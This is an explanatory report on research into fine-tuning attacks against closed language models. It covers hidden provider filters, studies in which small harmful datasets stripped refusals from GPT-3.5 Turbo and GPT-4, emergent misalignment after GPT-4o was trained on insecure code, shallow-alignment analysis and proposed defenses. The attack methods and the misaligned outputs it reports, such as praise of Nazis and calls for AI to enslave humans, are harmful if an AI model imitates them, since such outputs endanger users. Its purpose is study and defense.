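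The check can also change between one run and the next. In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a tuned GPT-4.1 mini model had failed even though an earlier model with the same data, seed and settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, but did not explain what went wrong. The customer's report is unverified. If a study trains some models before such a change and others after it, a difference between two groups of models might reflect the date of training rather than the data.

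### Querying the tuned model

Finally, the researcher can send the harmful test requests, which may look like misuse to the provider. Partway through their GPT-4o mini test, Fraser and colleagues received an email warning that OpenAI had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the ten SORRY-Bench requests on promoting political beliefs. They could not resolve this before their deadline, so they dropped those ten requests and continued with the other 430. Leaving out 10 of 440 requests can shift the overall rate by at most about 2.3 percentage points, but it removes one of the 44 categories. A stricter response, such as closing the account, would have ended the experiment.

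Newer OpenAI models have further checks. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company has sorted requests by risk since it introduced GPT-5. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and may lose access to the model if it continues, usually after seven days. OpenAI may also delay an answer while it runs more checks, and it withholds the text if the answer fails them. It introduced these measures after the GPT-4o mini test, so they don't explain that result. Researchers can record an error or a missing answer, but if a filter replaced the answer with an ordinary refusal, they could not distinguish it from a refusal by the model.

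GPT-4o mini gave harmful responses less often after training on either dataset. Five models trained on Alpaca with different seeds were also safer on average, though the results varied widely. But a few answers from the tuned models, including a threat to kill someone for voting, were more toxic than any from the original. Fraser and colleagues therefore warn against relying on refusals alone, since a model can refuse more often and still give worse answers when it doesn't refuse.

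The researchers suspected that OpenAI was applying extra safeguards during training or when the model answered. They called such safeguards responsible, but concluded that they could say little about the direct effect of fine-tuning on GPT-4o mini. The evidence supports their caution, because the model may really have become safer, OpenAI may have repaired or limited the damage during training, or a filter may have hidden the damage afterwards.

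Grading errors can produce misleading results even without a filter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained open-weight models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Even for models trained on the Alpaca dataset, which were less likely to give incoherent answers, Llama Guard and the SORRY-Bench grader gave conflicting results about how safety had changed. Researchers can detect nonsense in a closed model's answers by reading them, unless the provider withholds those answers.

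### One measurement, two unknowns

A little algebra shows why a hidden filter is so damaging to the measurement. Let h be the tuned model's true harmful response rate, before any outside filter acts. Let f be the share of its harmful answers that filters stop. Out of n harmful requests, the model produces nh harmful answers. The filters stop nhf of them, which leaves nh(1−f) for the researcher to see. Dividing by n gives the observed rate:

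r = h(1−f)

The researcher knows r but neither h nor f, and one equation cannot determine both. An observed rate of 10%, for example, fits every row of this table, which assumes 200 test requests:

| True rate h | Share stopped f | Harmful answers produced | Stopped | Seen by the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
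| 100% | 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 |

The model in the first row refuses most harmful requests and the model in the last row refuses none, yet the researcher gets 20 harmful answers from each. Sending more test requests only makes the estimate of the observed rate more precise. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 6.6% to 14.9% with 20 harmful answers out of 200, and from about 9.6% to 10.4% with 2,000 out of 20,000. Even with the larger sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%.

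Comparing the model before and after tuning solves the problem only if the filters stop the same share of harmful answers both times. In that case, (1−f) cancels out of the ratio of the two observed rates, and the researcher learns how many times higher or lower the true rate became. But a provider might filter tuned models more strictly, and even an unchanged filter might stop a different share if tuning changes how the model writes. Suppose the observed rate falls from 20% to 15%. If there were no filters, the model became safer. But if filters stopped none of the original model's harmful answers and 70% of the tuned model's, the true rate rose from 20% to 50%.

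The simplest remedy is for the provider to mark every answer that a filter stopped. In the 200-request example, a count of zero would point to the first row of the table and a count of 80 to the third. Filters also stop some harmless answers, so the researcher would still need to see the withheld text or have someone grade a sample of it. The provider could also give approved researchers access to the tuned model without outside filters, so that they could measure h directly. A provider unwilling to do either could run the researcher's requests itself, with filters on and off, and report both rates.

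Researchers who knew h still could not isolate the effect of their data if the provider had intervened during training. To do that, they would need the provider to disclose what it added or changed, or to offer a run without the additions. Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023 that providers explain how their fine-tuning works, and argued that this may not be very sensitive because it need not reveal much about the base model. Researchers could also reuse the control from the open-weight experiment by training GPT-4o mini on its own answers through the same service and comparing that model with the one trained on Alpaca. Any difference would be easier to attribute to the data, provided that OpenAI's safeguards affected both models equally.

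For a business that uses a tuned model through the provider's service, the observed rate r is the better estimate of the risk to its users, because the provider's filters protect them too. But h, the rate without those filters, is the relevant number for explaining what fine-tuning does to a model, or for predicting what happens if the filters fail or someone steals the weights. A low r suggests that the service is working well, but it is only weak evidence that h is low.

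### What repeated runs cost

Repeating runs to measure the effect of the seed multiplies the cost. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 to train GPT-4o mini once on Dolly and $17.42 to train it once on Alpaca. The datasets had the same number of pairs, but Dolly contained more tokens. Five runs on each would cost:

5 × $37.95 + 5 × $17.42 = $189.75 + $87.10 = $276.85

To save money, the team repeated only the Alpaca run with different seeds, so their Dolly result for GPT-4o mini rests on a single tuned model. One Dolly run and five Alpaca runs cost $125.05 before any evaluation. Not repeating the Dolly run saved $151.80, but the team could not tell how much the Dolly result depended on chance.

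Adding the control that trains the model on its own answers would double the number of runs. If those runs cost the same, training would come to $553.70. Evaluating the three saved checkpoints from each of the original ten runs, with 440 requests sent five times to each checkpoint, produces 66,000 answers to grade. Microsoft's service also charges by the hour for a deployed model, even when nobody is using it.

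Most funded university groups can afford these sums, but someone working alone would find it harder. These are 2025 prices for a small model, and larger models or longer answers would cost more. For an experiment of this size, getting permission to train the model is a bigger obstacle than the price.

### Publication and replication

When writing up their results, researchers may be unable to explain why a closed model behaved as it did. Eight of the twelve researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed said that providers' interfaces lacked important information about the models. Their white paper also describes an author who explained a model's behavior by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, the author learned from several credible sources that it had not, so the explanation no longer applied. Researchers who fine-tune a closed model risk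 the same error if they assume that the provider's unknown method is ordinary supervised training.

Other groups can test such an explanation only while the model remains available. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o mini and its fine-tuned versions in January 2027, and customers cannot keep a copy. The table shows which kinds of follow-up become impossible once a model is retired, assuming no special arrangement with the provider.

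| Follow-up | What it requires | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the original answers again | Saved requests and answers, and a grader | Possible |
| Send the tuned model new requests | The tuned model | Impossible |
| Train again with new seeds | The original snapshot and a training service | Impossible |
| Repeat the experiment on another model | The data, the requests and another model that accepts training | Possible, but not a direct replication |

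The loss is especially serious when a result is disputed. Suppose a second group trains a newer closed model on Alpaca in 2027 and finds that its refusals weaken. This would not show that Fraser and colleagues were wrong about GPT-4o mini, because the model, training method and filters might all be different. It would also be too late to ask OpenAI for an unfiltered run on the old model, unless the company had kept it.

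Researchers can still preserve much of an experiment if they plan for the model's retirement from the start. The most important records are the exact training data, the test requests and every raw answer, including repeated answers to the same request. They also need the system prompt, temperature, seeds, snapshot name, dates and job logs, along with any warnings, errors or blocked runs. With these, another group can look for grading mistakes, recalculate the uncertainty and apply a new definition of harm years later. Some answers may be too dangerous to post publicly, but the team can share them with other researchers on request.

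Researchers also need to preserve the grader, since a closed model used for grading can become unavailable. Fraser and colleagues ran the grader supplied by the makers of SORRY-Bench on their own hardware. When a study has to rely on a closed model, the next best option is to save the model's decisions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort test prompts by intent, checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with 78% of its labels. If they keep the prompts and labels, others can check that work after GPT-4o is no longer available, though they won't be able to use it to label new prompts.

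## What outside researchers found when they could fine-tune closed models

Between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI was still opening new models to fine-tuning, outside researchers fine-tuned three of its best-known models and published the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost most of its refusals after training on ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning also removed refusals from GPT-4, a far more capable model. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o produced answers that expressed admiration for Nazis and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

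This history covers only OpenAI because its rivals gave outside researchers less access. *AI labs can boost external safety research* lists what developers had done for outside researchers by around the time OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning. It records no fine-tuning of frontier models at Google DeepMind, and none at Anthropic "except for Ryan".

### GPT-3.5 Turbo and the ten examples

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. By early October, Qi and colleagues had published a study of it. The team, from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford, used the same service as any other customer, with a grant of credits from OpenAI. They could choose only the training data and the number of epochs. For comparison, they fine-tuned an open-weight model, Llama-2-7b-Chat.

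Their test had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit. The table gives the harmful response rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% to 87.0% | 0.3% to 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
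| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request), and the researchers kept that prompt for testing. In the first row, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from about 6 harmful answers to 293 after training that cost less than $0.20.

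The harmless datasets did less damage, but they matter more to an ordinary business. The researchers describe a company that tunes a model for a school tutoring app and assumes the original safeguards are still in place. They also tried mixing safety examples into the training data, a remedy that a provider could apply without the customer's help. With 500 of them added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after tuning was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, so doubling the number of examples brought no further improvement, and both rates were still far above the original 5.5%.

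Researchers could have discovered with Llama alone that a little fine-tuning can undo safety training. But they would have underestimated the effect for OpenAI's customers, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose more in every row. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it rose 26.3 percentage points, compared with 15.8 for Llama. OpenAI controlled most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training settings and may have used more aggressive ones, so the larger rise doesn't show that the model is more fragile.

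Researchers needed access to the closed model to test OpenAI's own precautions. The company already screened customers' training data, but as far as the researchers could tell, their harmful examples did not trigger the screening. GPT-4 gave the highest harm score to all 100 of the examples they showed it, so a stricter check was technically possible. That check would not have stopped fine-tuning on Alpaca, which contains nothing to flag.

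This surprised people who had assumed closed models were safer. Andy Zou, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who had studied other attacks on chatbots, described an "overriding assumption" that commercial services were inherently safer than open-source models, according to Tech Newsday's *Fine-tuning can bypass AI safety guardrails*. In an account published by Stanford HAI, the team wrote that removing the safeguards took about the same cost and effort for both models.

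The results may no longer apply to OpenAI's service, because GPT-4o mini appeared to become safer when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets in 2025.

### GPT-4, by permission

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested the reasonable hope that a stronger model would better retain its safety training, using the most capable model then available. Five of the six authors were at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the sixth was at Stanford. OpenAI did not yet sell fine-tuning for GPT-4, but it shared access with a few academics in 2023, and *AI labs can boost external safety research* lists Daniel Kang, one of the Illinois authors, among them. The study was part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, in which researchers attacked the system to find its weaknesses before others did.

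Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples and tested it on 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original model answered 4 of them (6.8%), and the fine-tuned model answered 56 (94.9%). With so few requests, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, from 2.7% to 16.2% before fine-tuning and from 86.1% to 98.3% after, but they are far apart. The researchers noted that three of the four requests the original model answered may not have broken the terms.

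The 94.9% is not directly comparable with the 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo because the two studies graded answers differently. For the 94.9%, one author graded the answers by hand, without knowing which model had produced them, and counted an answer as harmful even if it also tried to talk the user out of the idea. For the 88.8%, Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader and counted only answers that received the worst score. The comparison shows little more than that the two results agree on the direction and rough scale of the damage.

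Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the tuned model was still capable. Its score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, compared with 69.0% for the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tuned model also lost about two points on a set of mathematics problems and three on a test of common sense. These results matter because an incompetent model would be of little use to a criminal, even if it answered every request.

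Without access to fine-tune GPT-4, researchers would still have known that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, because other teams had already done it to GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But they would have had no public evidence about the most capable models. No open-weight model of the time matched GPT-4, so a skeptic could have kept arguing that the problem would fade as models improved. A result from one model can't establish a trend, but it showed that greater capability did not by itself prevent fine-tuning from removing refusals.

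The permission also let OpenAI learn of the problem before it sold the service widely. After the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI added mitigations. When the researchers reran the experiment, OpenAI filtered out some harmful prompts, but their original training examples still got through. In May 2024, a Microsoft employee, AliciaFrame (2024), announced a public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning on Microsoft's cloud, with automated checks on both the training data and the tuned model's output. It is unknown whether the Illinois study influenced those checks.

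Researchers have since found that the safeguards on commercial fine-tuning could still fail. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes one such case, involving a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model.

### GPT-4o and the insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in February 2025, grew out of a different project at Truthful AI, a research group directed by Owain Evans. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the group wanted to know how much models understand about their own behavior. They trained GPT-4o and other large models on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The trained model became more willing to take risks and described its approach to decisions as "bold", although words like "risk" did not appear in the training data. The group then trained models on insecure code.

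OpenAI was selling GPT-4o fine-tuning to ordinary customers by then, so the team probably needed no special permission. Their dataset had 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to a Japanese summary from Nature Asia. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

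The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions and does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use. The controls are stronger evidence that the effect is real. In one, the researchers paired the same prompts with secure code, and the model showed no misalignment, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reported. That rules out coding practice, or fine-tuning as such, as the cause. In another, the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The code was nearly the same, but most of the broad misalignment disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

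The amount of data mattered too. Models trained on 500 different examples showed little misalignment, while training on 6,000 had a strong effect. Ten examples had been enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so the two kinds of damage probably arise in different ways.

The discovery did not strictly require a closed model, because the team also found the effect in an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and others have since produced it in many more. But the team first came across it in a closed model, and a weaker effect might have been easier to dismiss. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a Colombian news report, gives a rate of 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o. It also quotes Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia, who was not involved, as saying that small models barely change while more powerful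 ones carry the malice over to other areas. Two OpenAI models are thin evidence that the effect grows with capability, especially since outsiders don't know how the company trained either. Still, someone who worked only with small models could easily have underestimated the effect.

*Nature* published a version of the study on 14 January 2026. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says that researchers still need to find out why the effect occurs and how to prevent it. OpenAI is due to retire GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

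### OpenAI's follow-up

Within four months, in June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, all at OpenAI, reproduced the result on GPT-4o and extended it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained the model on either good or bad answers. Bad advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, and good advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

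No customer could have run some of their experiments. In one, they used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning it on bad advice misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version. Qi and colleagues had interpreted the loss of refusals as the removal of a guardrail, but this model had no such guardrail to lose, so emergent misalignment needs another explanation.

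Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, and narrowed 2.1 million patterns to ten that strongly controlled misaligned behavior. The most influential was most active on text in which morally dubious characters were speaking. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This fits Evans's view that the model is most likely playing a role, which Qureshi reports in a summary of a podcast interview with him. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on GPT-4o, but *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found related patterns in four open-weight models.

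The follow-up also had some reassuring results. Training on answers written by people, instead of by a model, caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The damage also looked easy to repair. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the model trained to write insecure code gave no misaligned answers after further training on just 120 examples of secure code.

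That repair may be less complete than it looks. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that later harmless training can hide emergent misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original training data. A score of 0% on questions about money or politics would not rule this out. Outside researchers with fine-tuning access to GPT-4o could have tested the repaired model on programming questions, and some existing customers still can until January.

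OpenAI has continued to study the subject, asking in a post on its alignment blog whether good behavior also generalizes, so that rewarding it in one field, such as health, improves a model's behavior in others.

### How each team got access

The table separates the ways these teams were able to train a closed model. It includes the 2025 study of GPT-4o mini by Fraser and colleagues and, for comparison, OpenAI's internal work.

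| Study | Closed model | Ordinary customer access | Special permission | Laboratory collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes, with a grant of credits | None reported | No, but they told OpenAI before publishing |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | No, because it was not on sale | Yes | Yes, a red-teaming effort with OpenAI |
| Betley and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Probably | None known | None known |
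| Fraser and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o mini | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Not needed | Not needed | The researchers were OpenAI staff |

More of these findings came from ordinary access than from special permission. Ordinary access was most useful for the unexpected discovery of emergent misalignment. Evans's group was not looking for it, so they could hardly have described the experiment in an application months earlier. With an ordinary account, they could move from fine-tuning on risky bets to fine-tuning on insecure code without asking anyone. Qi and colleagues used ordinary access to test the service that customers were buying, which a special arrangement might not have reproduced.

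With OpenAI's permission, Zhan and colleagues could fine-tune a stronger model than paying customers could, and they had a direct way to report problems to the people who could fix them. But the developer chooses which researchers get this access. OpenAI is now ending fine-tuning access for customers, so future fine-tuning research on its models will depend much more on that choice.

### Whether these papers help attackers

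Readers of the 2023 studies learned that removing a model's safeguards was possible and cheap. The researchers knew this was a real drawback of publishing. Qi and colleagues point out that even their harmless-data result could be misused, since an attacker might look for innocent-seeming datasets that do the most damage. In their policy brief for Stanford HAI, they also criticize other researchers for publishing detailed descriptions of cyberattacks and links to malicious websites.

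Researchers can report a weakness without publishing everything needed to exploit it. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publication. They withheld their own test requests and nearly all of the models' raw answers, and said they would release their code without the complete data. They gave separate results for a public set of less practical harmful requests so that others could check the work. They recognized that OpenAI might fix the problem and so make their experiment impossible to reproduce, but considered that acceptable if it made the service safer.

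The GPT-4 study is a harder case because it describes its procedure in some detail and was published while its training data could still pass OpenAI's checks. The researchers could have waited for a better fix. Hardly anyone could fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, which limited the danger. Microsoft had automated checks in place by the time it opened its public preview in May 2024, but there is no public evidence that they would have stopped this dataset.

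Another reply is that attackers already had open-weight models, which they could train without a provider watching. This argument is strong for the GPT-3.5 Turbo study, since fine-tuning removed Llama-2's safeguards just as cheaply, but weak for GPT-4, which had no open-weight equivalent.

*Emergent Misalignment* probably helped attackers the least, because someone who wants dependable help with a crime gains little from a model that gives malicious answers to a fifth of a chosen set of questions. Curto disagrees to some extent, as he thinks the main risk is that such a model becomes a highly effective tool for people with bad intentions. The study was most useful to developers and customers who might cause this misalignment by accident, and not publishing it would have left them exposed without hindering anyone who meant harm.

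The case for publication also rests on the fixes that followed, and the record of those fixes is uneven. Zhan and colleagues document a direct but partial response by OpenAI. Qi's team could report nothing specific from OpenAI beyond ongoing discussions about improving safety. By June 2025 the company was also checking fine-tuned models before customers could use them, but no public document links that check to either 2023 study.

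The research has also helped researchers develop defenses. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* uses AI systems to inspect a tuned model and its training data for signs of deliberate harm. One of these auditors examined the tuned GPT-4.1 model, found that its safeguards failed under particular conditions but held in ordinary use, and rated the risk as critical. Building such an auditor requires harmful tuned models to test it on. OpenAI has adopted the same kind of experiment for its own releases. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a near-final version of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to measure how much harm it could do.

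## What research on shallow alignment and defenses needs

Outside researchers needed little more than a fine-tuning service to measure the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Explaining the damage, or testing a way to prevent it, usually takes deeper access. Research on shallow alignment is an example. Shallow alignment means that safety training has its effect mostly in the first few tokens of an answer, and it is a leading explanation of why refusals are so fragile. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on two families of open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Three of the eight authors had worked on the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three others were at Google DeepMind.

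### How deep the alignment goes

The measurement compares an aligned model with its base, the version that had only the initial training. Researchers give both the same harmful request x and the same partial answer y_<t, then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token:

D_t = Σ_v p_aligned(v | x, y_<t) × log [p_aligned(v | x, y_<t) / p_base(v | x, y_<t)]

Here t is the position in the answer, v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p_aligned and p_base are the two models' probabilities. D_t is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they differ more.

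Suppose only two tokens were possible, one leading toward a refusal and one toward compliance:

| Position | Aligned model (refuse / comply) | Base model (refuse / comply) | D_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 1.48 |
| 20, after 19 harmful tokens | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.02 |

By position 20 of this invented answer, the safety training has almost no influence. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The answers came from a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that the 2023 team had fine-tuned, so this study of open-weight models used data that required earlier access to a closed one.

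They also found that a base model with no safety training looks safe if its answer starts with a refusal. When they made the Llama-2-7B base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing the opening of a model's answers, without changing how the base model continues from there.

This makes refusals easy to undo. Call a harmful answer h, its first token h_1 and the rest h_>1. The probability of the whole answer is

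p(h | x) = p(h_1 | x) × p(h_>1 | x, h_1)

If the two factors are 0.001 and 0.9, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0009. Training that raises only the first factor to 0.5 increases that probability to 0.45. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and saw the largest changes in the first few tokens. The harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. For harmless data, they suggest only that early tokens may play an important role.

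### Training a model to recover

If the trouble is that safety training stops after the opening, one remedy is to train the model to turn back partway through a harmful answer. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, written h_≤k, and learns to continue with the refusal. Training minimizes

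α × E[−log p_θ(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log p_θ(y′ | x′)]

E is an average over the training examples, θ is the weights being trained, and p_θ is the probability given by the model with those weights. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′, so that the model stays useful. The coefficient α, set at 0.2, balances the two terms. The value of k was zero in half the cases, and otherwise the researchers drew it at random from 1 to 100.

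Retraining Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such safety examples made it much less likely to continue a harmful answer. Given the first five tokens of one, the original model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model also stayed safer than the original after later fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

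The researchers would have preferred to build this into the original safety training. They had Llama 2's full weights, but Meta had not published the training process, so they retrained the finished model instead.

### Holding the first tokens in place

The other remedy acts while a customer fine-tunes the model. It lets training change later tokens fairly freely but resists large changes to the first five. The loss is

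L = −E Σ_t (2/β_t) × log σ(β_t × log [p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t)])

The customer's data supply the prompt x and the target answer y. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β_t sets how strongly training resists change at position t. The effect is easier to see in the weight that this loss puts on each token's ordinary training signal:

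w_t = 2σ(β_t × log [p_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)])

At the start the two models are identical, so w_t is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose training has then raised a target token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10. The weight now depends on where in the answer the token stands:

| Position | β_t in the experiment | Weight on further training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
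| 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 6 onward | 0.1 | 0.89 |

At positions 2 to 5, training has nearly stopped pushing. In the experiments, the restraint preserved most refusals at a small cost in performance:

| Training data | Model | Harmful response rate, ordinary loss | Harmful response rate, restrained loss | Task score, ordinary to restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.9% | 4.6% | Not applicable |
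| 100 harmful examples | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 81.6% | 1.9% | Not applicable |
| Dialogue summaries | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 to 50.1 |
| School mathematics | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 to 37.4 |

This defense works only where the provider runs the training, because anyone who holds a model's weights can train with the ordinary loss instead. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend it for services such as OpenAI's fine-tuning API, but customers can't try it there.

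### Why a fine-tuning API falls short

With an ordinary fine-tuning API, researchers can measure the harmful response rate before and after training if the provider's filters allow it, but they can't make most of the other measurements in the 2024 study.

Computing D_t requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, for a text the researcher has chosen, from both the aligned model and its base. An interface that reports only the few most likely tokens at each position in the model's own answer provides only part of this data, and for only one of the two models. Measuring the size of each token's gradient during training requires access to the weights. Training with the restrained loss requires a custom loss function and the original model's probabilities at every step.

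Recovery training comes closest to being possible. A customer could write answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. But unless the service let the customer exclude the opening from the loss, ordinary training would teach the model to produce the harmful opening as well as the refusal. Data screening might also reject the file, because every example would contain harmful text.

### Later revisions of the account

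Papers from 2025 and 2026 largely agree that safety training concentrates on early tokens, but they disagree about why, and about whether deeper alignment is the right goal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this concentration to the way all language models are trained. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive a stronger training signal than later tokens.

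Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that training hardly changes the later tokens of a refusal, because models tend to continue whatever they have begun. Once an answer opens as a refusal, the base model already assigns high probability to the rest, so those tokens add little to the loss. The proof assumes that the later tokens are almost certain. In the Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose steeply after the opening but only to around 0.5, which they accept as support for a weaker version of the claim.

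The same tendency limits recovery training. Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained this way still failed in roughly a fifth to a third of tests where harmful text appeared after the answer had begun as a refusal, depending on the length of the harmful text. When the harmful text came first, it failed in 4% to 21%. Their version of the training always used a 50-token opening instead of a random length, so these results may understate how well the 2024 method works. Training on harmful text at many points in the answer cut the failure rate to between 3% and 6%.

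*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines a model's internal activations and reports that, even deep into a harmful answer, they still indicate that it is harmful. The signal is clearest at the marker that opens the model's turn, which the researchers reinsert partway through the answer. This suggests that safety training affects the model more deeply than its output shows, and that the model continues the answer despite this internal signal.

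Researchers also disagree about whether it is bad for safety alignment to be concentrated in the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) treats extending alignment deeper into the response as progress. It measures how much alignment lowers the log probability of each token in an unsafe answer, and reports that a new training schedule raised the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0 at token positions 20 to 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the early concentration and uses it by having the model assess the request and decide whether to answer before it replies. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares the aligned model with its base to find the tokens that matter most for safety, then restrains those tokens during fine-tuning. All three rely on comparing token probabilities between two versions of a model, which an outsider cannot do properly on a closed model.

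### Where defenses act

Surveys usually sort defenses by when they act. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) uses three stages: the original safety training, the customer's fine-tuning, and the period after it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar stages but splits the last into detecting damage and repairing it. For the question of access, it helps to treat checks on the submitted data and protections that work while the model answers as separate stages.

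Before release, a developer can try to make the model itself resist later training. One method, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and teaches the model to keep a high loss on harmful examples afterwards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), the successor to SafeTuneBed, tested TAR and six other defenses of this type on three open-weight models. It scored harm from 0 to 1 and, for each attack, searched 40 training configurations for the one that produced the highest harm score without making the model much less capable. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Most of the other defenses did no better. Testing defenses of this type requires access to the model's weights and control over its safety training.

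Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the initial training data, so the model has less to reveal if its refusals fail. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge, such as biological risks, but not for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. An outsider would have to train a model from scratch to test filtering.

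The simplest check on submitted data runs each training example through a content filter. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini ran OpenAI's moderation model over the datasets for eight harmful fine-tuning jobs, and most of the datasets drew no flags. In one dataset that was 1% harmful by design, the model flagged only examples from the other 99%. This test needs only the data and a moderation model, although the provider's actual screening may be stricter.

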